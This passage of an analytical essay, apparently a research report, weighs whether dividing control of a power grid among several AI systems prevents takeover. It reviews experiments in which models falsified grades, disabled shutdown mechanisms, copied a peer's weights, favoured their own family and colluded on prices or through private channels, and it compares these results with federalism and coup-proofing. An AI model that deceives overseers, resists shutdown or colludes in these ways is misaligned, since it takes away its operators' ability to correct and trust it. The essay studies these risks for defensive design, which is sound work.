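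Suppose that after each day there is a probability p that the game continues. Two colluding agents can each expect

1 + p + p² + … = 1 / (1 − p)

points. An agent that betrays the other gets 2 points that day, one for its own cookie and one for stopping the other's theft, and then nothing if the other stops all its later thefts. Collusion is therefore at least as good as betrayal whenever p is at least one half. Two systems that meet 288 times a day, under contracts that last for years, are far above that.

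Drexler's remedy of fixed models without memory would help, because a checker that has no memory of a favour can't return it. Christiano adds that if agents pursue only their next payoff, each decision is effectively made by a separate agent with little power to carry out a complex plan. A checker could probably work without memory, but a dispatch system could not, because it needs a record of what the power stations were doing an hour ago. Even a checker could find traces of past favours in the logs if it had access to them.

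Withholding the strategic picture from the systems also makes the grid harder to run well, because operators need a common view of the network. Owners could still hide which models fill the other roles, but models trained on much the same public text may already have a good deal of information about one another and about how operators try to keep them apart.

Owners can meet most of Drexler's conditions for a few slow decisions, such as who may log in, which protective settings to change, when to revoke a system's credentials, and whether to install a new version of a model. Each time, they could start fresh checkers from several lineages, show them only the proposal and the evidence, and pause the decision for engineers to review if any checker objects. Owners can't meet the conditions on communication and repetition in routine control of the grid, so there they would have to assume that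 the systems might cooperate, and limit what the systems could do together before people cut them off.

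## What have AI systems done when they could help one another?

AI systems have helped one another against their instructions in several experiments and in at least one real incident. The evidence is strongest for copies of the same model. Models from different developers can also coordinate, and mixing them made coordination harder in some experiments and easier in others. None of these experiments tested whether AI systems would help one another do anything as serious as seizing a power grid.

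### Sparing another AI from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from six developers tasks that, if done honestly, would shut down another AI system. In some tasks, the model graded the other system's work and had information that a low score would end that system's use. In others, it managed the server that held the other system's weights. Nobody told the models to protect the other system, but all eight sometimes did. They inflated failing scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights elsewhere.

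Models protected another system most often when it had a good record of working with them. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for such a partner in 99.7% of runs. That figure covers one model in one condition, and protection was weaker, but still present, for partners with a poor record. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly instead of acting in secret, and argued that its partner deserved an appeal. Operators can see an open refusal and work around it, so it is much less dangerous than a falsified score.

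Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four other models and also found this behaviour, but not in all of them. Some overrode the shutdown, some refused to take part, and some complied fully.

If models protected only models from the same developer, an owner who wants to split control could solve the problem by buying checkers from other developers. The abstract of the study by Potter and colleagues compares partners by how cooperative they had been, not by who made them. So the study shows that models from several developers will protect another AI system, but not that a Google model would protect an Anthropic model.

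### Would they do the same for a person?

In September 2026, other researchers repeated the experiment on five of the eight models, running each combination of model, task and partner 50 times. The models again protected their partners, and in most tasks did so more often when the partner had a better record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20 points.

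The original team then reran its own unchanged set-up on Gemini 3 Flash and also got different results. Google may have changed the model without changing its name. More reasoning before acting also affected the results, making Gemini 3 Flash more protective but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. An owner therefore can't assume that a rate from one of these tests will hold for the same model on a grid.

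The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the shared history the same. Across the four models tested this way, protection did not differ significantly between the AI system and the person. This is evidence against a special loyalty to AI, which should have led models to protect the AI system more. The behaviour looks more like a reluctance to harm a good colleague, which models could have learned from human writing or from safety training that taught them to avoid harm in general.

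*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found contrasting evidence on a related question, how readily models adopt a group's opinion. Models showed the strongest favouritism towards groups of other AI systems. Agreeing with a group is different from shielding one of its members, so both findings could be right.

A lenient checker is a problem whatever its motive. Suppose the engineers on the example grid suspect one of the seven systems and ask all seven to vote on revoking its credentials, which takes five votes. The suspect votes no, so at least five of the other six must vote yes. If each of the six independently has a 10% chance of sparing the suspect, the vote fails about 11% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, it fails about 34% of the time. Models protected partners most when they had a good shared record, and these six would have worked with the suspect for months, perhaps without a complaint.

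Those figures apply only if the six decide independently. As with the cheating rates of individual models, we can't tell from each model's protection rate whether several would spare the same system at once.

Owners could probably reduce the problem by limiting the information they give a checker. A checker can grade switching plans without being told who wrote them, how well it has worked with the author, or what will happen to the author if the plans fail.

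### Favouring one's own family

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested more directly whether models treat related models better. The study put five models from five developers in seven situations where each could help another AI agent, for example by giving up computing time or comforting it after a hostile review, and varied which model the other agent was.

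Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped models from their own family more than models from other families, while Grok 4.3 helped other Grok models less. The average rates at which a model helped its own family and other families differed by up to 13 percentage points.

Claude seems to have responded to the other agent's name. In one situation, it shared resources 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8", but only 15% of the time with the real Opus 4.8 labelled "GPT-5.5". Across the combinations tested, the label had a clear effect on sharing, but the underlying model did not.

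This is partly good news for owners, because hiding names is far easier than buying unrelated systems. But a compromised system could also claim to be a related one. Claude's explanations rarely mentioned the other agent's identity, so an auditor who read them would probably have missed the bias. Claude usually said that it shared with agents labeled Claude because sharing was efficient, and that it kept resources from agents with other labels to focus on its own task.

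Cassel and colleagues don't claim that this favouritism leads to collusion. For an agent, giving a relative some computing time is much milder than hiding that relative's sabotage.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing experiments show how far AI systems can coordinate just by observing one another, as systems on a shared grid could. They also test several conditions that Drexler expected to hinder collusion.

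In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents sell competing products and set prices over hundreds of rounds. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and showed them their rivals' past prices, but never suggested that they coordinate. The competitive price, at which neither of two sellers could gain by changing its own price alone, was 1.47. Two agents built on the same model settled at about 1.80, or 22% higher.

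Some differences between the two agents weakened this coordination. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and 7% above when one had no access to its rival's past prices. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning agent, an older kind of program that learns by trial and error without using language, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level and never settled.

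A difference in size hardly affected coordination. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Buying a large and a small model from the same family would therefore be a poor way to prevent coordination. The main experiments used only this one family of models, so they don't show what happens when models come from different developers.

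Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, because prices were 36% above the two-seller competitive price with three sellers, 11% above it with four and 3% above it with five. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so these figures understate the markups. The table compares each group's prices with the competitive price for that number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula.

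| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Increase | Share of the way to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

Collusion weakens with four or five sellers, but less than the published percentages suggest. Three sellers colluded more successfully than two and reached the full monopoly price. The five sellers' prices never settled, and the published figure for them is based on the lowest price any of them charged at the end.

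In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used the same kind of market to compare models from different developers. Each market had four sellers, which ran on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in various combinations. On Lee's scale, zero means the sellers made only the competitive profit and one means they made as much as a monopoly would.

| The four sellers | Average score | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
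|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini and Claude colluded more together than either did alone. Prices averaged 2.08 in markets with two of each, very close to the monopoly price of 2.05, compared with 2.29 in all-Gemini markets and 1.91 in all-Claude markets. Models colluded far less in the market with one model from each developer. Neither this result nor the one for Gemini and Claude remains significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

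The four-way market may have failed to collude because it included GPT, rather than because it had a variety of systems. In most of GPT's own markets, prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, so its negative score doesn't show that it competed. Markets that included GPT seldom settled. An erratic system might similarly disrupt a plot on a grid, but it would also disrupt the legitimate coordination that keeps the grid running.

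The sellers in both studies were following their operators' instructions to make money. The results show that models from different developers can coordinate without exchanging messages, but not that they would do so against their operators.

### A private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose members all had the same assigned goal. The teams scheduled meetings, divided up software jobs, or moved patients and supplies between hospitals. The researchers gave two members of each team a private channel and did not suggest using it against the rest. An AI judge scored the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The researchers also calculated whether the two members' actions left them better off than their teammates.

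Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's score by about half a point on average, but the pair's actions did not reliably benefit it. The pair's advantage grew with 11 of the 19 models, close to what chance would produce. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage grew with 15 models. In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair gained from a private channel without that instruction, but the researchers had picked that model because it had already shown a large effect.

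Some of the behavior counted as collusion was very mild. In one example, an agent privately tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which most operators would be happy with. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra way to talk.

When researchers told two agents to collude, the pair achieved its aims more reliably if one of them controlled the supplies that all the hospitals needed. The system that grants access on the example grid would have a similar position, so owners should watch it more closely than the rest. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against independent information each reduced collusion significantly. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so the study provides little evidence about whether using models from different developers would help.

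### Copies and mixed groups

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of copies of the same AI system with mixed groups. Each agent took a quiz, had only some of the answers, and was not allowed to share them. The agents could not message one another directly, so they could share an answer only if they independently chose the same place to leave it and look for it.

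Averaged over five small open models, agents obtained and used a forbidden answer in 17% of their opportunities in groups of two copies, 39% in groups of 16, and 56% in groups of 128. Copies of a model tend to think of the same place and different models tend not to, so groups that mixed two models shared less than the average of the corresponding groups of copies. The gap was 11 percentage points in a group of eight split evenly between two models, which is about the size of the example grid. Most of the sharing in mixed groups was among copies of the same model.

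Whether the systems helped one another depended on willingness as well as ability. Groups of 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers when a rule forbade it, but did so in 55% of opportunities when the researchers removed the rule. Other models often broke the rule. In a wider comparison of 14 models, the more capable ones did not share more.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated a case outside such games in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents running on OpenAI's models had cooperated against their instructions in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

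Copies don't always cooperate. Cassel and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" once they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted. The sabotage fits the earlier argument that a reward for reporting could set copies against one another if each pursued its own score.

### How much does a different developer help?

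Copies of the same model will probably coordinate easily, because they share default choices and some models are more helpful when they see a familiar name. Different models from one developer may have the same advantages, but there is less evidence about them. The OpenAI incident involved several of the company's models, and the favouritism Cassel and colleagues measured applied to model families. Neither shows how much less two different models from one developer would cooperate than two copies.

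Using models from different developers removes some of these advantages but doesn't prevent coordination. Gemini and Claude came closer to a monopoly's profit together than apart, and models from six developers protected an AI partner in at least some tests. The most important gap in the evidence is whether they would protect a partner made by another developer just as often. Researchers could test this by repeating the shutdown experiment with a copy, a related model and an unrelated model as the partner, once with the partner's name visible and once with it hidden.

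None of these experiments measured how often a system would report a plot that others invited it to join. They were also short or low-stakes compared with running a grid, where the same systems would work together for years and could gain far more from an alliance.

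## Has federalism protected governments from capture?

Experiments on AI systems have been short, but divided governments have existed for centuries, and the people in them have had strong reasons to form alliances across the divisions. A federal constitution splits power between a national government and the governments of states or provinces, partly to prevent capture, in which a faction, firm or family gains lasting control of an institution meant to serve the public. Federalism has a mixed record of preventing capture. Families have run provinces for decades inside democratic countries, and researchers disagree about whether federal countries are more corrupt than unitary ones. Germany's federal system failed to stop the Nazi takeover because the constitution let the national government override the states and because the party had followers in every state.

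### Madison's two arguments

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, defended it in essays while the states were deciding whether to ratify it. In *Federalist 51* (1788), he argued that it would give Americans "a double security" by dividing power first between the national government and the states, and then among separate departments within each. The national and state governments would control each other, and each would also control itself.

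Madison's other argument, in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), was that a large republic would cope better with factions than a small one, although many people at the time thought a free republic had to be small. He reasoned that a small society has fewer distinct interests, so one of them is more likely to make up a majority. The members of that majority are also fewer and live closer together, so they can more easily "concert and execute their plans of oppression".

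Together, the arguments predict that a faction in a federal country can capture a state more easily than the nation. Suppose a country has three states of equal size, and a faction has the support of 60% of voters in the first, 35% in the second and 25% in the third. It wins the first state but has only 40% support nationally. If it had 55% in every state, it would win all three and the nation, so dividing the country would make no difference. Madison's protection therefore depends on the faction's support varying from place to place, just as a vote among AI systems depends on the systems not failing together.

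### When local elites win

Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), asked when a small unit of government is easier to capture than a large one. In their model, two parties compete for the votes of poor, middle-income and rich citizens. Informed voters judge the parties partly by their policies. Campaign spending sways uninformed voters, and poorer citizens are less likely to be informed. Some of the rich fund a lobby, which gives the parties money in return for favourable policies.

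Each party then chooses the policy that maximises a weighted sum of citizens' welfare. A poor citizen's weight is just the share of poor citizens who are informed. A rich citizen's weight is

r + ℓ × h × u × G

where r is the share of the rich who are informed, ℓ is the share of them who fund the lobby, h is how strongly money moves uninformed voters, u is the share of all voters who are uninformed, and G is the party's chance of winning. The lobby pays more to a likely winner, so a safe seat increases capture.

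Suppose half the voters are poor, 40% have middle incomes and 10% are rich, and that 40% of the poor, 60% of the middle group and 80% of the rich are informed. Then 48% of all voters are uninformed. If we set h at 5 for illustration, the weights are as follows.

| Situation | Poor citizen | Middle-income citizen | Rich citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every voter is informed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Even race, half the rich fund the lobby | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
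| Even race, all the rich fund the lobby | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Certain winner, half the rich fund the lobby | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The size of a government's jurisdiction doesn't appear in the formula. Local and national governments are captured to the same degree if all districts have the same mix of people, the same political swings and equally well-organised elites, and if a simple majority decides national elections. Madison's prediction holds if the rich find it easier to organise in a small place, which raises ℓ, or if voters know less about local politics than national, which raises u.

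Other conditions can reverse this result. If each district has its own unpredictable swings, no party can be sure of winning locally, so the lobby has less reason to pay. But if half the districts are safe for one party and half for the other, local capture is worse, because every local race has a near-certain winner while the national race is close.

A party in a national campaign can move its money to the most unequal districts, where uninformed voters are most common and each payment buys the most support. In the simplest version of the model, this makes the national government as captured as the most captured local one. If extra spending brings diminishing returns, national capture falls between the levels in the most and least captured districts. Decentralising would then help people in fairly equal districts and harm those in very unequal ones. In a longer version of the work, Bardhan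 and Mookherjee (1999) also found that sharing national power between parties, as in a coalition, limits national capture.

Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that theory can't settle which level of government is easier to capture. It does give reason to doubt that division alone helps, since it gives no protection when districts are identical and their votes swing together.

### What the cross-country studies measured

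Economists have mostly tested this with data on corruption, a rough substitute for capture. In *Decentralization and Corruption*, Fisman and Gatti compared 57 countries using averages for 1980 to 1995. They measured decentralisation by the share of government spending that went through state and local governments, which averaged 20%. They measured corruption with risk analysts' ratings, rescaled from 0 (least corrupt) to 1 (most corrupt). With income, civil liberties and population held fixed, a country whose state and local share was ten percentage points higher scored about 0.07 lower on corruption.

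Corruption might also reduce decentralisation, because corrupt national officials have a reason to keep control of spending. Fisman and Gatti therefore used only the differences in decentralisation predicted by the origin of each country's legal system. The estimated benefit grew by about two thirds. But this method works only if legal traditions affect corruption mainly through decentralisation, and Fisman and Gatti acknowledge that other economists' work seems to cast doubt on this. When they replaced the ratings with a measure based on German exporters' reports of kickbacks, the main estimate was smaller and less reliable.

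*The causes of corruption* (Treisman, 2000) found that business risk surveys rated federal countries as more corrupt than unitary ones. This result and Fisman and Gatti's could both be right, because Fisman and Gatti measured local spending and Treisman measured federal structure. A national government can give its councils large budgets with detailed instructions on how to spend them, while a federal constitution can give states power over police and business licences but little money. Corruption could therefore be lower where more spending is local and higher where states have independent power.

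Later work cast doubt on both results. Fan, Lin and Treisman (2008) report in *Political decentralization and corruption* that the benefit of local spending weakened once researchers accounted for national religious traditions, and that the harm from federalism disappeared as they added more countries.

The ratings may also mislead. The World Bank's index gave Argentina and Macedonia about the same score for perceived corruption in 2000, but in a survey Argentines were three and a half times as likely as Macedonians to say that an official had sought a bribe from them in the past year. Fan and colleagues wondered whether experts were partly guessing a country's corruption from factors they believed cause it. If so, a study that relates those factors to the ratings would mostly reflect the experts' beliefs.

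A survey asked managers of more than 9,000 firms in 80 countries about bribes in their line of business. A country's federal structure had no significant effect on the answers, but the number of tiers of government did. With one more tier, the chance that a firm always had to pay bribes rose by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of about 9%, and the chance that it never had to pay fell by 6.7 points, from about 33%. The pattern appeared in poorer countries but not in richer ones.

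Fan and colleagues explain this as overgrazing. A single corrupt ruler would keep bribes low enough for firms to survive and keep paying. If officials in five offices each demand a bribe without regard for the other four, the total can be higher than any of them would choose. In this case, dividing power makes the abuse worse because the abusers don't coordinate. The owner of a grid would have a similar problem if several AI systems were compromised separately and each misused the part it controlled.

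In the most recent meta-analysis, *The Distribution of Executive Power and Corruption*, Dawson, Schwenk and Xezonakis (2025) combined more than 1,000 estimates from 71 studies. Decentralised spending tended to go with less corruption, and decentralised political power with very slightly more. In a conference version, they described the political effect as close to zero. Several of the results depended on which countries, years and other factors a study included.

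These studies give little support to Madison's claim that small units are easier to capture, but they are a weak test of it. A family that already controls a province's politics may not need to pay bribes, so low bribery doesn't rule out capture. A national average can also hide one badly captured province among twenty sound ones.

### Provinces under one family or party

Case studies can show local differences that averages hide. *Boundary Control* (Gibson, 2005) examines authoritarian provinces in countries with democratic national governments. Gibson estimates that there are hundreds of such provinces worldwide, and counts the southern United States before the mid-twentieth century as a massive example.

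Carlos Juárez first became governor of the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero in 1949 and dominated its politics for half a century. By 2002 the provincial legislature was putting portraits of him and his wife, Mercedes Aragonés de Juárez, on postage stamps. Then people linked to the provincial elite and security services were implicated in the murders of two young women, and large local protests drew the national press. Aragonés was governor by then. In April 2004 President Néstor Kirchner used the federal power of intervention to remove her, order the couple's arrest and appoint an official to run the province.

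Gibson argues that a provincial ruler tries to keep every conflict local, where he is stronger, while his opponents try to bring in national allies. He calls the ruler's strategy boundary control. In *Boundary Control in Democratizing Mexico*, Gibson (2013) recounts how the governor of the Mexican state of Oaxaca chose his own successor in 2004. The leaders of two national parties pushed their weak local branches into a joint campaign against him. The governor's candidate won only narrowly, amid widespread reports of fraud, and the governor's party finally lost the state in 2010.

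National governments often leave such rulers alone. A provincial boss can deliver votes and legislators to a president, who may decide not to remove him for fear of losing that support. Madison was right that a national government can check a state, but its officials may have reasons not to.

Local capture did not spread to the whole country in either case, which is what a partition is supposed to achieve. But in Santiago del Estero, the national government had to override the provincial government to end the capture, and a president could use the same kind of power against a province that had done nothing wrong.

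### How Germany's states lost their independence

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution was an override that let the president take emergency measures to restore public safety and order. In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen led the national (Reich) government, which the Nazis had not yet joined. Social Democrats were prominent in the government of Prussia, by far the largest state, which covered about two thirds of the country according to JTA's report *Martial Law Declared in Prussia* (1932).

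On 20 July 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg issued the *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932). It made the chancellor, Franz von Papen, commissioner for Prussia, which made up most of Germany. Papen could now dismiss Prussia's ministers, take over the prime minister's work and choose other people to run the ministries. The ordinance took effect with only two signatures, Hindenburg's and Papen's own.

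Prussia's interior minister, Karl Severing, called the order unconstitutional and told the press that he would yield only to force. No revolt followed. Weimarer Republik's *July 1932*, a chronology, attributes this to divisions in the labour movement and the army's determination to suppress any uprising. The army answered to the Reich, so Prussia had no comparable force of its own.

Prussia's defenders went to court. On 25 October the judges ruled that the president could temporarily suspend a state government's authority but could not remove the government completely and permanently, according to Weimarer Republik's *October 1932*. But the Reich's commissioners already controlled the ministries, and they carried on as before.

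Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and inherited this arrangement. The next day, the *Ordinance of the President About the Commissioner for the State of Prussia* (1933) gave the commissioner's powers to Papen, now vice-chancellor. A week after Hitler's appointment, Hindenburg used the *Ordinance of the President to Restore Organized Government in Prussia* (1933) to give the commissioner the powers that the court had left to Prussia's ministers. The stated reason was that Prussia's response to the ruling had caused confusion in government. Papen signed this decree too, on the chancellor's behalf.

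The Reich government took control of the other states within weeks. After a fire at the parliament building, Hindenburg issued the Reichstag Fire Decree on 28 February. The decree, which the GHDI document collection published in English as *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People* (1933), let the Reich government temporarily take over a state's powers if the state failed to restore order. It did not require anyone outside the Reich government to confirm that a state had failed, and it obliged state and local authorities to obey.

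The Nazi party supplied the people who used this power. Some smaller states, which already had Nazis in their governing coalitions, had submitted in February. In the first half of March, the Reich put commissioners in charge of the rest. According to history notes from the University of Oregon, state governments gave way to ultimatums, blackmail and intimidation by the SA, the party's paramilitary force. In Württemberg, a police commissioner appointed by the Reich led the overthrow. State governments thus faced both legal orders from the Reich and a Nazi organisation on their own streets, which served the same leader.

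Bavaria had seemed the state most likely to resist, according to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, a historical encyclopedia, but the Nazis took power there on 9 March. A diplomatic report published by the US State Department describes how arrests of monarchists and left-wing leaders soon persuaded Bavaria's government that resistance was futile. Its premier, Heinrich Held, resigned. Prussia's ministers, who had also sued over the February decree, then decided to drop the case.

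Two laws made the result permanent. The *Preliminary Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire* of 31 March 1933 dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's, which voters had just elected. It reallocated the seats according to each state's vote in the national election of 5 March, excluding the Communists. This overrode the choice of anyone who had voted for a different party in the state election. Any future dissolution of the national parliament would also dissolve the state parliaments.

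The *Second Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire* of 7 April 1933, less than ten weeks after Hitler took office, placed governors over the states outside Prussia. The president appointed the governors on the chancellor's nomination. They could appoint and dismiss state governments, and state parliaments could no longer vote those governments out. In Prussia, the chancellor held the governor's powers himself. Deutschlandmuseum's *Germany becomes a centralized state* concludes that the states had become entirely meaningless.

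Germany partly supports Madison's argument about size. In March 1933, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote and needed a coalition partner, even though they already held the chancellorship and thousands of their opponents were under arrest. But they could use the override without winning a majority, because they held the central offices.

The power to override state governments may have mattered more than the party network. Papen took control of Prussia without a mass party, using only the decree and the threat of the army, while the SA had no legal authority over a state government. The network probably explains why the later takeovers were so fast, since commissioners found willing helpers in every state. One case can't show what would have happened if either had been missing, or whether a Germany without states would have fallen sooner.

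### When one party holds several offices

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that party loyalty can weaken checks between branches of government without any emergency decree. Madison had expected members of Congress to resist a president who took too much power, because their own ambitions depended on the strength of Congress. Levinson and Pildes argue that politicians' ambitions depend far more on their party. Congress and the president compete much as Madison expected when they belong to different parties, but much of that competition disappears when one party controls both branches, even though the constitution hasn't changed.

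One proposal would give the opposition party some official powers, such as the power to investigate the government. People who want to check the president would then have the power to do so, rather than that power resting with an office that the president's allies may come to hold.

State governments, too, mostly challenge the national government when the other party runs it. In January 2025, 22 states, all with Democratic attorneys general, sued to block an order by President Trump that denied automatic citizenship to some children born in the United States. Republican attorneys general had been just as active in suing President Biden's administration. A count of the checks on an American president should therefore start with the states that the president's opponents control, rather than with all fifty.

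States also run American elections, so a party that controls a state can change the rules under which voters could remove it. *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (2022), by the political scientist Jacob Grumbach, introduces a State Democracy Index that combines 51 indicators for the years 2000 to 2018, including how fairly states draw their electoral districts and how easy they make it to vote. Grumbach compared states where party control changed with states where it didn't, and found that Republican control of a state's government was associated with a large fall in its score. Closer competition between the parties, polarisation and a changing population made little difference.

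Grumbach argues that the interests of groups in the national party coalitions shape democracy in the states more than conditions within each state do. On this view, state governments of the same party act more like branches of one organisation than like separate experiments.

The index depends on which practices count as undemocratic and how heavily each one counts. People who think strict identification rules protect elections will not accept a lower score for them as evidence of decline. The result may also owe a lot to one unusual round of map-drawing, because Republicans won many state legislatures in 2010, just before the states redrew their districts. Another party might have done the same if it had won as widely then. That would change what we can conclude about Republicans, but many states would still have moved together after one national swing.

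### From parties to AI systems

The German case applies fairly directly to AI systems. The states were formally separate, but a common allegiance made that separation ineffective, and common training could do the same to AI systems with separate owners and passwords. If the seven systems on the example grid shared a secret loyalty, dividing duties among them would give little more protection than the state borders did in April 1933.

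The other is the danger of a central override. On the example grid, the system that grants access is in the same position as the German president, so a plotter would target it first. Removing the override altogether would be a mistake, because a compromised system might then keep control of its part of the grid for as long as the Juárez family kept its province.

Owners could make an override less attractive by limiting what it does. Papen's commission let him both dismiss Prussia's ministers and choose their replacements. An override that could only disconnect an AI system, with human engineers choosing the replacement, would be much less useful for a takeover, though it could still be used to cause an outage. The German court ruled that the ministers' removal must be temporary, but the ruling had no effect because nobody ended the removal. On a grid, any emergency permission could expire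 after a few hours unless engineers outside the system renewed it.

In Gibson's cases, provincial rulers survive by keeping outsiders from seeing or joining local conflicts. A compromised AI system could do the same if it wrote the only records of its own district. To prevent this, the owners would need to equip each district with meters and logs that the local system could not alter.

The comparison is weak where it depends on differences between people. Officials have their own careers, home towns and memories, and even members of one party join it for different reasons. Severing refused to leave office, Prussia's ministers sued twice, and the Nazis had to arrest and threaten people to get their way. If seven copies of a model shared a hidden loyalty, probably none would resist as Severing did, and nobody would need to threaten any of them into cooperating. The copies might diverge if each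 kept its own memories for years, but they would start with the same dispositions. History therefore probably makes dividing power among copies look safer than it would be.

The comparison with federal states is less one-sided when the AI systems come from separate lineages. Owners can at least limit communication between AI systems, whereas no constitution could stop Germans in different states from reading the same newspapers and joining the same party. Owners can also run the same test on a system thousands of times before giving it any power, which voters can't do with a politician.

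## Has dividing armed forces prevented coups?

Many rulers have feared that their army would seize power, and have divided their armed forces to prevent it. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The ruler keeps a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the army's chain of command, so that no single force can take over alone. Counterbalancing is probably the closest human precedent for splitting control of critical systems among several AI systems, because the forces being divided are the ones that might seize power.

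When rulers divide their armed forces into rival groups, coups fail more often, but soldiers attempt them at least as often as before. The rival forces have also sometimes gone to war with each other.

### A second army near the capital

In a successful coup, a small group seizes power quickly and the rest of the state soon accepts it. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, argues that a force meant to stop a coup therefore doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. The force has to be close enough to the seat of government, and strong enough, to fight any disloyal troops that arrive there. It should have the same kinds of weapons as the army, so that plotters take it seriously, and get its orders through some channel other than the defence ministry.

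Saudi Arabia met these conditions partly through geography. In the 1970s it decided to station the regular army at bases near its borders. It placed units of the National Guard, which recruits from tribes long loyal to the royal family, between those bases and the capital.

Quinlivan counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, half of them successful. By 1999, Hafez al-Asad had ruled Syria for 29 years and Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq for 20. Both had a second army, but they had also filled key posts with relatives and members of their own communities, and had set up several security agencies to spy on the army and on one another. Their survival therefore doesn't show how much the second army contributed. Quinlivan also chose three regimes that had lasted. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, objects that many earlier studies also selected lasting regimes, which makes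 it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept these rulers in office.

### Why a rival force resists

Most soldiers don't want to fight other soldiers or end up on the losing side. Coup plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing a television station and announcing their victory. When Niger's presidential guard detained the president in July 2023, the army command backed the guard the next day and said it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces.

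A force with a separate command has more to lose from a coup than an army unit does, because a new military government might disband it or put it under the army. Suppose a coup has an 80% chance of success if a unit stands aside and a 30% chance if the unit fights the coup, and that the unit loses 2 points by fighting. An army battalion that would lose 1 point under the new rulers expects to lose 0.8 points by standing aside and 2.3 by fighting, so it stands aside. A presidential guard that would lose 6 points under them expects to lose 4.8 by standing aside and 3.8 by fighting, so it fights.

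This depends on what the guard believes. If the plotters persuade it that they would have a 75% chance of succeeding even if it fought, it would lose 6.5 points on average by fighting and would do better to give up. The plotters could also promise to spare the guard, but it would have little reason to believe they would keep the promise once they held power. AI systems that could verify one another's promises might not have this problem.

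Counterbalancing might also work by making plots harder to organise, since officers of separate forces seldom meet. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, compared the two explanations using sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she concludes that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by keeping the forces from coordinating. If the same is true of AI systems, giving some of them a reason to oppose a plot would protect a grid more than cutting the links between them.

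Jin writes in *Coup-proofing* that Gabon's gendarmerie, a militarised police force, played a crucial part in stopping a coup attempt in 2019. A guard can also help just by protecting the ruler. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* finds that, in coups from 1950 to 2017, plotters succeeded more often when they captured the leader, and that a presidential guard made capture less likely.

### More failed coups, but no fewer attempts

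For her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to compile data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She recorded who supervised each force, who served in it, how it was equipped and where it was deployed, which allowed her to separate forces that could plausibly stop a coup from those that existed only on paper.

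She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. The army's strength doesn't seem to explain the result, because it was only weakly related to counterbalancing and to whether coups succeeded.

But counterbalancing was not associated with fewer coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin attributes the increase to officers' resentment of their new rival. Officers may also have a reason to act before the new force is ready to fight, though that wouldn't explain why established forces fail to deter them.

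Rulers may create new forces because they sense a coup coming, in which case the danger of a coup led to the new forces rather than the other way around. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin openly acknowledges that her data can't rule this out. The possibility is serious because *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) reviews other research which found that leaders who think a coup is likely almost always divide their forces.

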